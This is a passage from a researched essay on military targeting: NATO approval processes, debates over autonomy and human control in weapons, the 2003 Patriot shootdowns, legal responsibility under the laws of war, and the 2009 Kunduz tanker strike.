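The main legal question is now proportionality. The commander must weigh the expected harm to people in the flats and at the pumps, and to civilian property, against the advantage of cutting the brigade's fuel. The lawyer advises the commander, who is responsible for the decision. NATO calls for formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, particularly in the second and fourth phases. An investigator could later use these records to find out who knew about the bus drivers.

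How much control a board provides depends on how it works. A commander who hears the weaknesses in a file and sometimes refuses is exercising judgement, while one who approves all two hundred files in a stack is mostly relying on the staff who prepared them. Both would produce the same prioritised list, so an outsider would need to see the records to tell them apart.

### Who may approve an attack, and who may refuse

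Commanders can approve only attacks within their target engagement authority. The North Atlantic Council sets the permitted level of collateral damage for each operation. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's military operations, passes target engagement authority to the joint force commander but may keep part of it. The joint force commander may give a smaller share to the components. The limits can depend on the type of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected civilian harm. NATO's general principle is to delegate control "as low as is reasonably possible".

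If attacking the depot exceeds the joint force commander's authority, the file goes to the Supreme Allied Commander's headquarters. A Strategic Targeting Board there can send it back for more work or pass it to a Target Clearance Board, where the Supreme Allied Commander approves it, rejects it or sends it to the Council. Requests to attack a restricted target, to take a place off the no-strike list, or to attack something outside the approved target sets also go to this headquarters. Referral brings in people with more political responsibility, but they know the depot only through its file and are no more likely to think of the ambulances if the file omits them.

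Individual countries can also refuse. Each may keep an official at one of the headquarters, called a national approval authority, who can decide on that country's behalf with the help of legal, policy and targeting advisers. This official applies the country's own law and policy, and refers targets beyond his or her authority to the government at home. Officers long called this official the "red card holder", but the 2021 doctrine dropped the term. Governments can also declare certain targets sensitive, even when NATO has not, and review them separately.

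A national refusal may not prevent an attack. Suppose the commander assigns the depot to Dutch aircraft and the Dutch representative refuses because of the flats. The commander can still ask another ally to attack it. The refusal is much more likely to prevent the attack if no other country has a suitable weapon, or if the aircraft need an air base in the country that objects. In most cases, then, a red card gives a government firm control over its own forces but much weaker control over what the coalition does.

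### Does target selection happen here?

Ekelhof uses target development to argue that people mostly select targets before any weapon comes into play. By the time a crew takes off for the depot, analysts have picked it out of the enemy's supply system, a board has validated it, and a commander has ranked it above other targets. The guidance system only has to steer the bomb to a set of coordinates. Ekelhof concludes that software influencing what analysts look at may matter as much as software in a weapon, or more.

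The argument is convincing for a target like the depot, which does not move. It is weaker for dynamic targeting, but Ekelhof's article deals mainly with deliberate targeting. If the commander approves the brigade's fuel lorries as a category, a person or a weapon still has to pick out a lorry on the road that afternoon. If a weapon's sensors do it, the weapon is selecting a target in the ordinary sense of the word, within limits that people have set.

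The current order of the phases also complicates Ekelhof's point that target selection need not be directly connected to weapons. Ekelhof follows an earlier edition of the doctrine and treats the prioritised list as the main product of the second phase. In the 2021 edition, the commander approves that list in the fourth phase, after specialists have studied the available weapons. Staff may well validate the depot as a target before anyone has considered which bombs to use, but the final choice depends partly on the damage the bombs would do to the flats.

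Ekelhof's estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting comes from only one interview, on 18 May 2017, with an intelligence operations specialist at the Pentagon. An operations officer might have given a lower figure, and Ekelhof leaves open whether the estimate is accurate. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Intelligence staff could well put in most of the working hours on the depot, since analysis takes months and a board meeting takes minutes. But hours are a poor measure of control, because the commander's refusal might take ten seconds and would override all of that work.

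The five functions support Ekelhof's view better than the percentage does. Intelligence staff decide which sites to study, which facts to put in a file and how confidently to state them. A commander can refuse any target on the list but will rarely think of one the analysts left out.

### How European forces work now

A process with this many checks takes time that European forces may not have in a major war. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, contrasts counter-terrorism campaigns, which might involve one planned operation every few weeks and a few dynamic strikes a day, with a large war in which targets could number in the hundreds each day. One European general described wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day. A board that spent five minutes on each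 target and worked around the clock would get through 288 a day.

Staff may have examined the targets of a fast campaign well before it began. The American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 reportedly included nearly 900 strikes in its first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. Tollast and colleagues say this was possible only because the attackers had combined decades of data. Staff can review a fixed site months before a war and store the file, but the file may be out of date when the bombing starts.

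Preparation helps much less against a moving enemy. Tollast and colleagues consider a British brigade facing a Russian army formation, whose headquarters alone could present 40 to 45 targets, including fall-back sites. One such army has 170 drone crews. Many of these targets would move, hide or send out false signals. Britain is therefore building a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. One of its aims is to carry out many more dynamic strikes, which leave less time for a board meeting.

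In Britain, a Targeting and Effects Directive defines what forces may target and who can take which decisions. Ministers and senior officials keep the decisions on very sensitive targets. According to Tollast and colleagues, they grew used to close involvement in sensitive operations during the "war on terror". In a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to approve most strikes, partly because the enemy would disrupt communications with London. Ministers may be reluctant to delegate these decisions, because pictures of the damage appear on social media at once and the public expects ministers to answer for it.

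*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, an air power centre that serves NATO, also warns that the alliance cannot handle hundreds of targets a day and calls for a complete redesign. It recommends cloud computing and AI, which it predicts would raise capacity more than tenfold without more human targeteers. If that proved right, each targeteer would have less than a tenth as much time for each target.

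The team behind the Digital Targeting Web has adopted the principle "automation by default, human by exception". Another principle is that legal and ethical checks must speed up operations, not constrain them. Tollast and colleagues object that checks inherently slow a process down because they add steps. Checks do slow a single strike, although better software could shorten a search for nearby hospitals without weakening it. Tollast and colleagues also met practitioners who doubted that such rigorous safeguards were necessary, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them.

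The study draws mainly on conversations with British officials, officers and companies, so it is better evidence about Britain than about Europe. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which all sell technology to armed forces, supported it financially, but its doubts about speed and automation do not seem to promote their products.

Tollast and colleagues advise ministers either to get used to more delegation and risk, or to set more precise limits in advance. In a large war, a minister could not rule on every fuel depot, but could order that nobody below a certain rank may approve an attack on fuel storage within 200 metres of housing. The decision on the depot beside the flats would then go to a more senior officer, if someone had recorded the flats on the map.

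## What is left to decide at the tactical level?

Tactical planners and crews receive a target that other people have chosen, along with limits on how to attack it. Suppose the joint force commander approves a limited attack with small bombs on the depot's pump house and assigns it to the air component. Eleven of the framework's 24 steps remain, five to plan the mission and six to carry it out. The people involved can rarely swap the depot for a better target, but they can change the details of the attack, delay it or call it off.

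### Planning the mission

In UNIDIR's framework, tactical planning begins with the target's location, type, size and material. For the pump house, planners would want to know whether the roof is concrete or sheet metal, because a fuse that suits one may make the bomb ineffective against the other.

They then consider how the weapons will behave in the real surroundings, including how fragments will spread, and any risks that the collateral damage estimate left out. If they learn that school buses fill up at the depot at the planned hour, they can reschedule the attack. They can also choose a flight path that avoids the flats, so a bomb falling short or long is less likely to hit them.

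Contingency planning deals with what could go wrong. UNIDIR's examples are losing a supply ship, being unable to hit every planned target, and losing communications. Any of these may require someone to reassess whether the attack is still lawful. If the aircraft with the small bombs turns back with a fault and the other carries only a large one, the estimate for small bombs no longer applies. Planners may also decide in advance whether a crew that loses radio contact should attack or go home.

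Ground staff check the equipment and may modify it to suit the mission and the weather. Some modifications need legal analysis. The crew then gets a briefing, which should repeat the main rules of engagement, the relevant law and any special instructions. According to Ekelhof's post for the ICRC blog, a pilot on a planned mission typically receives a description of the target, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. The pilot can do little to check this information, which condenses months of other people's work.

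### Carrying out the attack

The table lists UNIDIR's legal notes on the six execution steps alongside the choices that crews and their controllers may still have.

| Step | What people can still change | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Where to look, and whether to go on looking | Keep assessing the situation on the ground |
| Fix | Whether to accept that this is the approved target | Obtain and verify positive identification of a military objective |
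| Track | How long to watch before going on | Reassess the attack if the situation changes |
| Target | The timing, weapon or aim point, within the approved limits | Respect necessity, distinction, proportionality and precautions |
| Engage | Whether to fire, wait or cancel | Suspend or cancel the attack if going ahead would break the law |
| Assess | Whether to recommend another attack | Check that the target was legitimate, that civilian losses were proportionate and that the attackers followed the rules |

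Positive identification means establishing that an object is the intended military target. A crew can identify the pump house correctly and still attack unlawfully if the brigade stopped using the depot yesterday and someone knew. The crew's sensors may not show who gets the fuel, even if they confirm that it is the right building.

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If a drone operator sees buses lining up at the pumps ten minutes before the attack, the crew can circle until the buses leave. If the buses stay, the commander's approval does not by itself make it lawful to bomb them. This safeguard depends on someone watching the depot and being able to contact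 the crew before the bombs fall.

The assessment comes too late to help anyone hurt in the first attack, but it affects the decision about the next one. Proportionality depends on the harm expected before an attack, so a bad result does not by itself prove a violation. But if the first bomb starts a fire that spreads towards the flats, the crew can no longer call such a fire unexpected when deciding whether to drop a second bomb.

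### What an F-16 pilot decides

In the F-16 mission Ekelhof describes, the night attack on a military compound in cloud and heavy rain, little of this may be left to the crew. Finding the compound is mainly navigation, because planners have supplied the coordinates. At the fix step, the pilot typically does not confirm the target by eye but relies on the aircraft's systems and on the people who validated the target before take-off. The compound cannot move, so tracking it adds almost nothing.

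At the target step, someone would normally consider the law, the risk to civilians and the danger to friendly forces. But here the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should strike. Because the estimated risk to civilians is low, tactical command may let the pilot attack without radioing for approval, so the pilot can have the most formal freedom on a night when almost nothing is visible.

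At the engage step, the pilot presses the release switch when the bomb's computer suggests it, and cannot recall the bomb after that. The pilot may then be able to report only that the bomb hit, so others have to find out what it destroyed.

The pilot can still refuse to release the bomb, or turn back if the equipment fails or a controller calls off the attack. People disagree about whether this amounts to meaningful control. Article 36, a British campaign group that Ekelhof quotes, says that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The counter-argument is that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and so makes an informed decision. But the decision is informed only if the briefing was accurate, and on such a night the pilot would probably not discover an error.

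Ekelhof built this example mostly from interviews, since little has been written about what aircrews do, and chose conditions that limit the pilot's role. On a clear afternoon, a crew with a working camera might see the buses at the depot and break off the attack. The example therefore shows that a crew may decide very little, but not how often this happens.

### Faster decisions in dynamic targeting

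Suppose the commander has also approved the brigade's fuel lorries as a category of target. A pilot takes off knowing only which area to patrol and for how long. An hour later, a drone operator spots a tanker lorry on the road to the town. Someone must now find out whether it belongs to the brigade or to a civilian fuel company, check who else is on the road, choose from the weapons already on the aircraft, and get approval from whoever holds target engagement authority. They may have five minutes before the lorry reaches the first houses.

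The six steps are the same as for the F-16, but each one now involves a real judgement. Analysts and a targeting board had settled the fix and target steps for the compound days or weeks earlier, whereas people at the tactical level must do much of that work for the lorry, with less information and less chance to correct a mistake.

Dynamic targeting moves extra decisions down to the tactical level, but the pilot does not necessarily make them. Controllers brief the pilot in flight and, according to Ekelhof, pass on only the information needed to attack effectively. The pilot may not know what kind of target it is. In that case, whoever is watching the drone's video or the officer who approves the strike makes the important judgement.

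### Four degrees of human control

UNIDIR later asked experts how much of the execution phase they would hand over to machines. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021. The 198 participants came from 75 countries and had technical, military or legal expertise. Governments nominated some, and UNIDIR invited others independently.

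The exercises combined fix and track, which left five steps. For each one, participants chose among four options:

- **Full direct control:** a person performs the task, and the system has no autonomy.
- **Human in the loop:** the system performs the task but needs a person to validate specific actions. A drone hunting fuel lorries would pick one out and wait for permission to fire.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can correct or stop it. The drone would fire unless its supervisor intervened.
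- **Human off the loop:** the system acts with no human supervision or intervention.

These labels describe who acts, but not what that person knows. The F-16 pilot presses the release switch without seeing the compound, yet still counts as at least in the loop.

Participants first made their choices in the abstract and then for four invented situations, all in a land war between two states. The situations varied in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether there were people in it, whether its location was known, and how great the risk was to civilians and to civilian or dual-use infrastructure. Technical experts judged suitability by what machines could do, military experts by what would bring an advantage, and legal experts by what the law would permit.

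### What the experts preferred

| Step | General preference | How the groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | Most open to autonomy | Technical and military experts leaned towards on or off the loop. Legal experts preferred in the loop where civilians were at greater risk. |
| Target | More human involvement where civilians were at greater risk, less elsewhere | At higher risk, legal experts leaned towards full direct control. Technical and military experts would also consider in the loop. |
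| Engage | The strictest control in most scenarios | If the location was known and the risk to civilians low or absent, views split almost evenly over all four options. |
| Assess | The widest spread of views | Technical and legal experts clustered around direct control or in the loop. Military experts spread over in, on and off the loop. |

No scenario led the participants to accept or reject every degree of autonomy at every step. They reached no consensus, but most wanted people to keep some role in the process, and few chose either full direct control or no supervision throughout. They also thought the right degree of autonomy at one step depended on the steps before and after it. For example, a machine that searches freely is less worrying if a person checks what it finds.

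Participants were evenly split at the engage step. They were most willing to relax control over firing when the target's location was known and few civilians were at risk, both of which planners can often establish beforehand. This fits Roorda's view that planning can make a less discriminating weapon acceptable.

Participants were relatively relaxed about control over the fix step, which establishes what the target is, and strict about the engage step, when somebody acts on that identification. This is a weakness because strict control over firing may not prevent an attack on a bus if the machine has misidentified it as a military lorry and the person asked for permission has only the machine's label to go by.

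The participants also disagreed about communications. Some military experts valued machines that could keep working when the enemy jammed their radio links, while others objected that commanders would then lose track of the machines and be unable to intervene. The legal experts thought that validation or a veto might be acceptable in some circumstances, but they assumed that people could always communicate with the weapon. Where that was impossible, they wanted technical and military measures to stop the weapon from acting unlawfully.

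Noel Sharkey's position in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* is much stricter. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. He would accept a person choosing among several targets that a computer suggests, if there is time to deliberate, but not a person merely approving its only recommendation. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings in which operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. "In the loop" covers both choosing among suggested targets and approving a single one, so participants who chose that option may have had quite different arrangements in mind.

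The exercises also used scores to start a discussion, not to produce statistics. Persi Paoli and colleagues give no counts, so "most" could mean a narrow majority or nearly everyone. They conclude that systems performing every step without human control or supervision are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible, which is too firm a conclusion to draw from a discussion without consensus. They also judged feasibility in 2021 and assumed gradual technical progress, so their judgement is a poor guide to what machines can do in 2026.

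The exercises covered only the execution of an attack. UNIDIR dropped the earlier stages after a trial run to leave more time for discussion. It also excluded AI decision-support systems, surveillance systems, cyber weapons, and decisions to develop or buy autonomous weapons. The exercises would therefore have covered the drone that bombed the depot, but not an AI program that picked the depot out of thousands of possible targets.

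In 2021, UNIDIR was developing a second set of exercises on what it called the "invisible part of the iceberg". UNIDIR's (2023) list of its work on autonomous weapons and military AI includes no report on these exercises, and none appears to have come out since. The closest later work is the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). It offers 43 scenarios involving lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) on land, at sea and in the air, each with a list of legal questions. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) explains that the compendium deliberately leaves the answers to its users.

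### Self-defence and the Patriot shootdowns

The framework excludes self-defence, so it leaves out attacks that crews may have to decide on within a minute. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it (the operator is "in the loop"), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could hit by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many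 friendly aircraft fly.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, when the aircraft began its descent. The screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as a friend but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

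The crew could still have held fire, but other people's decisions had made that unlikely:

- Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them far too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- Trainers had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on false alarms.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
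- The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used.
- The people who wrote the return procedures for aircraft had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. US Central Command stressed this failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a reply from the equipment would have prevented the attack. But a system that treats a missing reply as evidence of hostility needs some protection against broken transmitters, and the British inquiry explains much better why the Patriot had so little.

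After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot could fire. Hawley says they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

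Crews could abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The safeguard also had a basic flaw, since the officer either did not know or did not remember that making the launchers ready would also permit them to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but real threats were so rare that mistakes made up a large share of the shots. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. A crew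 could therefore watch the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still have good reason to doubt it when it reported an attack.

People are also bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he had some interest in being proved right. But the British inquiry also criticised how operators were trained to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board independently called for more operator control.

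Removing the automation would also be risky. The board judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. Hawley also accepts that people could not keep up with a large salvo and that some defences must run almost by themselves.

The shootdowns fall outside the framework's scope but support its main claim. People made many of the critical decisions before either aircraft appeared on a screen, though some of these, such as the software's classification criteria and the length of crew training, are missing from the 24 steps. The framework does include rules of engagement and delegated authority, and the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, used both after the second shootdown to bar crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly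 for crews to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the new rule was never tested.

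## Who is legally responsible at each level?

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found causes in software, training and flight procedures as well as in the crew's decision to fire. An attack that kills civilians can have as many causes. The law imposes duties on states, commanders and individual soldiers, such as the duty to check what a target is, and makes the worst breaches crimes for which a court can punish a person. People can fail in a duty without committing a crime, so an unlawful attack may leave nobody to prosecute.

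### Who plans or decides upon an attack?

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol contains the main list of duties. It makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for taking precautions and keeping the attack proportionate. The Protocol covers wars between states and binds only those that have joined it. The United States has not joined, although it accepts many of the provisions. Similar rules apply under customary law to states that have not joined and to conflicts with armed groups.

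Article 57 applies to people according to what they do, whatever their rank. In the fuel-depot example, the joint force commander decides upon the attack by approving it. The weaponeers who recommend small bombs and the air planners who schedule it for noon are planning the attack. If the file goes up to a minister who personally approves the strike, the minister decides upon it too.

It is less clear whether Article 57 covers people who never consider a particular attack, such as the members of the North Atlantic Council, who had not heard of the depot when they approved military supplies as a target set. But the article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this is a binding duty in its own right. It is also wider than the article's other duties, because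 military operations include troop movements and deployments as well as attacks. On this reading, a general who set a needlessly high cut-off value might breach the duty before anyone had chosen a target. Quéguiner does not take the argument that far, and a duty this broad would be hard to enforce.

Switzerland feared that Article 57 would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally belong to senior ones. When it signed and later ratified the Protocol, it declared that the article's duties bound only commanders at the battalion or group level and above. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so the limit would have exempted a lieutenant who called in artillery on a village. Most delegations at the conference that drafted the Protocol had wanted the rule to cover junior officers in close combat.

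Switzerland withdrew its limit on 17 June 2005, and the treaty database of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) now lists only a Swiss declaration accepting an international fact-finding commission. Declarations by Britain, Australia and New Zealand suggest that legal duties extend further down the chain of command. They concern the information available to people responsible for "planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks". They would make little sense if the people who carry out attacks had no legal judgements to make, although they do not define who has duties.

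Responsibility is harder to assign to intelligence analysts, who seldom plan or decide upon attacks. Quéguiner writes that there are as many levels of liability as links in the chain. In his account, intelligence services answer for unreliable information, while planners and commanders answer for wrong decisions made on reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. He does not specify whether an analyst would be imprisoned, reprimanded or left unpunished while the state paid compensation.

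### Who must stop an attack?

The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack is also in Article 57, but that paragraph doesn't specify who holds it. Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty of every member of the armed forces, and gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. A pilot attacking a radar site noticed a church nearby and steered a bomb already in flight into the woods. On 14 April, planners began to doubt that a convoy was military and suspended their attacks for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look. They cancelled the operation when they learned that some of the vehicles were civilian. By then NATO aircraft had attacked the convoy several times, and Quéguiner thinks the planners could still be liable because they should have had doubts earlier.

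Soldiers cannot escape this duty simply by pointing to their orders. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows this defence for war crimes only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. A pilot whose briefing left out the buses at the depot could probably use this defence, but it would be much harder for one who saw a long queue of them and bombed anyway.

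A pilot can usually judge what a target is more easily than whether an attack is proportionate. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Spain and Belgium have declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, so a planner may see a benefit that a crew cannot. Quéguiner gives the example of a plan to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge achieves little if the army can use the next one, so a tank crew might think the civilian harm at its bridge is excessive even though the planners, who consider all the bridges together, do not.

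Quéguiner disagrees with some lawyers' conclusion that only the people who give the orders should be criminally responsible in such a case. If a tank driver sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge, the driver cannot assume that the planners allowed for them, and must at least pause to let them leave or ask for confirmation of the order. This division is workable because the driver can trust the planners about the bridge's value, but should not do so about people the planners may never have seen.

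### What must a commander know?

The law usually judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. It does not judge them by what investigators discover later, because commanders have to decide with incomplete information. States word this standard differently. Austria refers to information "actually available" when the commander decided, and Britain to information "reasonably available". Suppose a drone could have reached the depot in 20 minutes and shown the buses, but nobody sent it. A defence lawyer would prefer the Austrian wording, because the commander did not actually have the pictures. The British wording makes it easier to ask why the commander did not get them.

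According to Quéguiner, attackers who are in doubt must seek more information before attacking. They do not need to own advanced surveillance equipment, but they must use the most effective means reasonably available.

Criminal liability depends on what the commander actually knew. Under the Rome Statute, launching an attack is a war crime if the person launching it knows it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage. The table applies both tests to an attack on a genuine military target that kills many civilians.

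| What the commander believed | Lawful attack? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| That no civilians were there, after every feasible check | Yes | No |
| That no civilians were there, after skipping a feasible check that would have revealed them | No | Generally not |
| That civilians would die in clearly excessive numbers | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the commander has broken the law and the state is responsible for the breach, but a war-crimes court probably could not convict anyone.

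### Superiors, advisers and states

Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know the law, to prevent breaches and to report those that occur. The ICRC uses "commander" for everyone from strategic leaders down to a non-commissioned soldier with a few subordinates. It also holds that every member of the armed forces, whatever their rank, is personally responsible for obeying the law.

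Superiors can also be criminally liable for crimes that they neither ordered nor committed. This principle, called command responsibility, appears in Article 86 of the Protocol and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Under the customary rule, as stated by the ICRC, superiors are liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were committing or about to commit war crimes, and failed to do what they reasonably could to stop the crimes or punish those responsible.

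The Rome Statute holds military commanders to a stricter standard than civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if he or she "should have known" about subordinates' crimes, while a civilian superior must have known, or have consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. If a general and a defence minister both leave the same alarming reports unread, the general is easier to convict.

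Criminal responsibility for starting a war rests at the strategic level, because the crime of aggression applies only to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. The act must also be a manifest violation of the UN Charter. A president or a chief of staff could commit this crime. A pilot who bombs a depot could not, even if the war is illegal, but could still commit a war crime. The International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of a state outside the Rome Statute for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case, and any permanent member can veto a referral.

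The state itself has several duties. Article 82 requires it to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but commanders don't have to follow their advice. Article 36 requires it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of the tank-hunting machine would have to find out how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. Article 36 therefore covers the designers and buyers of weapons, who are among the people missing from the UNIDIR framework, but it binds their government and does not make them personally liable. Under Article 91, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation.

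| Level | Main duties | How a person could be criminally liable |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Start no unlawful war, and give no unlawful orders | Aggression, ordering war crimes, or failing as a civilian superior to stop them |
| Strategic commanders | Issue lawful rules and orders, train and supervise their forces | Ordering war crimes, command responsibility, or in some cases aggression |
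| Operational commanders and planners | Verify targets, take precautions, reject excessive attacks | Knowingly planning or ordering an unlawful attack, or command responsibility |
| Tactical commanders and crews | Keep checking, and stop an attack that has become unlawful | Knowingly carrying out an unlawful attack, or command responsibility for those with subordinates |

### The Kunduz tanker strike

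In September 2009, a German officer ordered an air strike in northern Afghanistan that led to more than a decade of legal proceedings. Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River. They then enlisted nearby villagers to siphon off fuel. About seven kilometres away was a base under Colonel Georg Klein, part of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) gives this sequence for the early hours of 4 September:

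- **00.15:** A surveillance aircraft found the tankers and sent back video showing vehicles and many people.
- **00.30:** An informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there.
- **00.48:** The aircraft left because it was low on fuel. ISAF headquarters told one of Klein's staff sergeants that it could send others only if ISAF troops were in contact with the enemy.
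- **About 01.00:** Klein declared "troops in contact", although there had been no contact.
- **01.10:** Two American F-15s arrived. Their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but Klein refused.
- **01.49:** The F-15s dropped two 500-pound bombs on Klein's orders.

The dead included Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many people died. German prosecutors thought the strike had probably killed or injured about 50 people, most of them Taliban. An Afghan presidential commission counted 99 dead, including 30 civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians. Germany voluntarily paid $5,000 for each of 91 people killed and to each of 11 injured.

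The German Federal Prosecutor General investigated Klein and the staff sergeant who had assisted him, and dropped the case in April 2010. The German war-crimes provision applied only if Klein had been certain that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he had expected no civilian harm. Klein had checked with the informant at least seven times, through a captain who considered the informant reliable. The nearest village was at least 850 metres away, it was the middle of the night, and the informant's description matched the video.

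The prosecutor also considered murder under the ordinary criminal code. Klein had meant to kill the people at the tankers, but soldiers have a defence if the killing is lawful under IHL. The prosecutor found the strike lawful because Klein had no reason to suspect that civilians were present and could not have taken further precautions in time. He added that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, these would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. Any breach of ISAF's rules of engagement was irrelevant, because the rules were stricter than the law.

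The finding about what Klein believed is much better supported than the finding that he could do nothing more. The seven calls were all to one informant, so they were not independent checks. The infrared video showed people as warm dots, which fitted a crowd of villagers as well as it fitted the informant's account. The prosecutor reasoned that a warning might have let the Taliban fighters escape. This explains why Klein refused the low pass, but not why he could not wait and watch while the tankers were stuck and two aircraft were overhead.

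A German parliamentary commission was more critical, concluding in 2011 that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated the rules of engagement, and that the strike was not proportionate and should not have been ordered. It still called his decision understandable because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers. The commission relied on information it had collected, so its view of proportionality does not show what a reasonable commander would have concluded that night.

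Hanan then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated properly. A German team had reached the site nearly eleven hours after the strike, by which time the bodies were gone, and Klein had been partly involved in some of the early interviews. The formal criminal investigation began six months later and lasted five weeks. The prosecutor closed it without hearing Hanan.

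In February 2021 the Court's 17 judges unanimously found no violation. They accepted that investigators faced real obstacles, including gunfire at the site, and that the prosecutor could use the reports of ISAF, the UN and the Afghan authorities. In their view, the exact number of civilian deaths did not affect Klein's criminal liability, which depended on what he had believed. The Court did not rule on whether the strike itself was lawful (Verfassungsblog, 2021).

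The judgment still matters for the rest of the chain of command. The Court held that Germany had to investigate these deaths even though they occurred in Afghanistan, partly because only Germany could prosecute its troops. Where necessary, such an investigation must examine how officers planned and controlled the operation as well as who used the weapons. The Berlin legal campaign group ECCHR was disappointed by the outcome, but in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021) it called the ruling significant for military operations abroad.

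### When nobody knows enough to be guilty

Kunduz was a fairly simple case, because one officer, Klein, gave the order and most of the information passed through his command post. Even so, different people had different pieces of that information. ISAF headquarters sent aircraft because of a false declaration. The pilots could not tell fighters from villagers, and at the command post only the captain was present when the informant's reports came in. But prosecutors could at least concentrate on what Klein believed.

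At the depot, the knowledge might be much more scattered. Suppose an analyst knows that buses queue there at noon, but not when the attack will happen. An air planner knows that the attack is at noon and that burning fuel could spread to the pumps, but doesn't know about the buses. The commander has seen an estimate of two casualties, which leaves out the buses and the fire. The pilot has only the coordinates and a short briefing. The bombs start a fire that kills thirty passengers.

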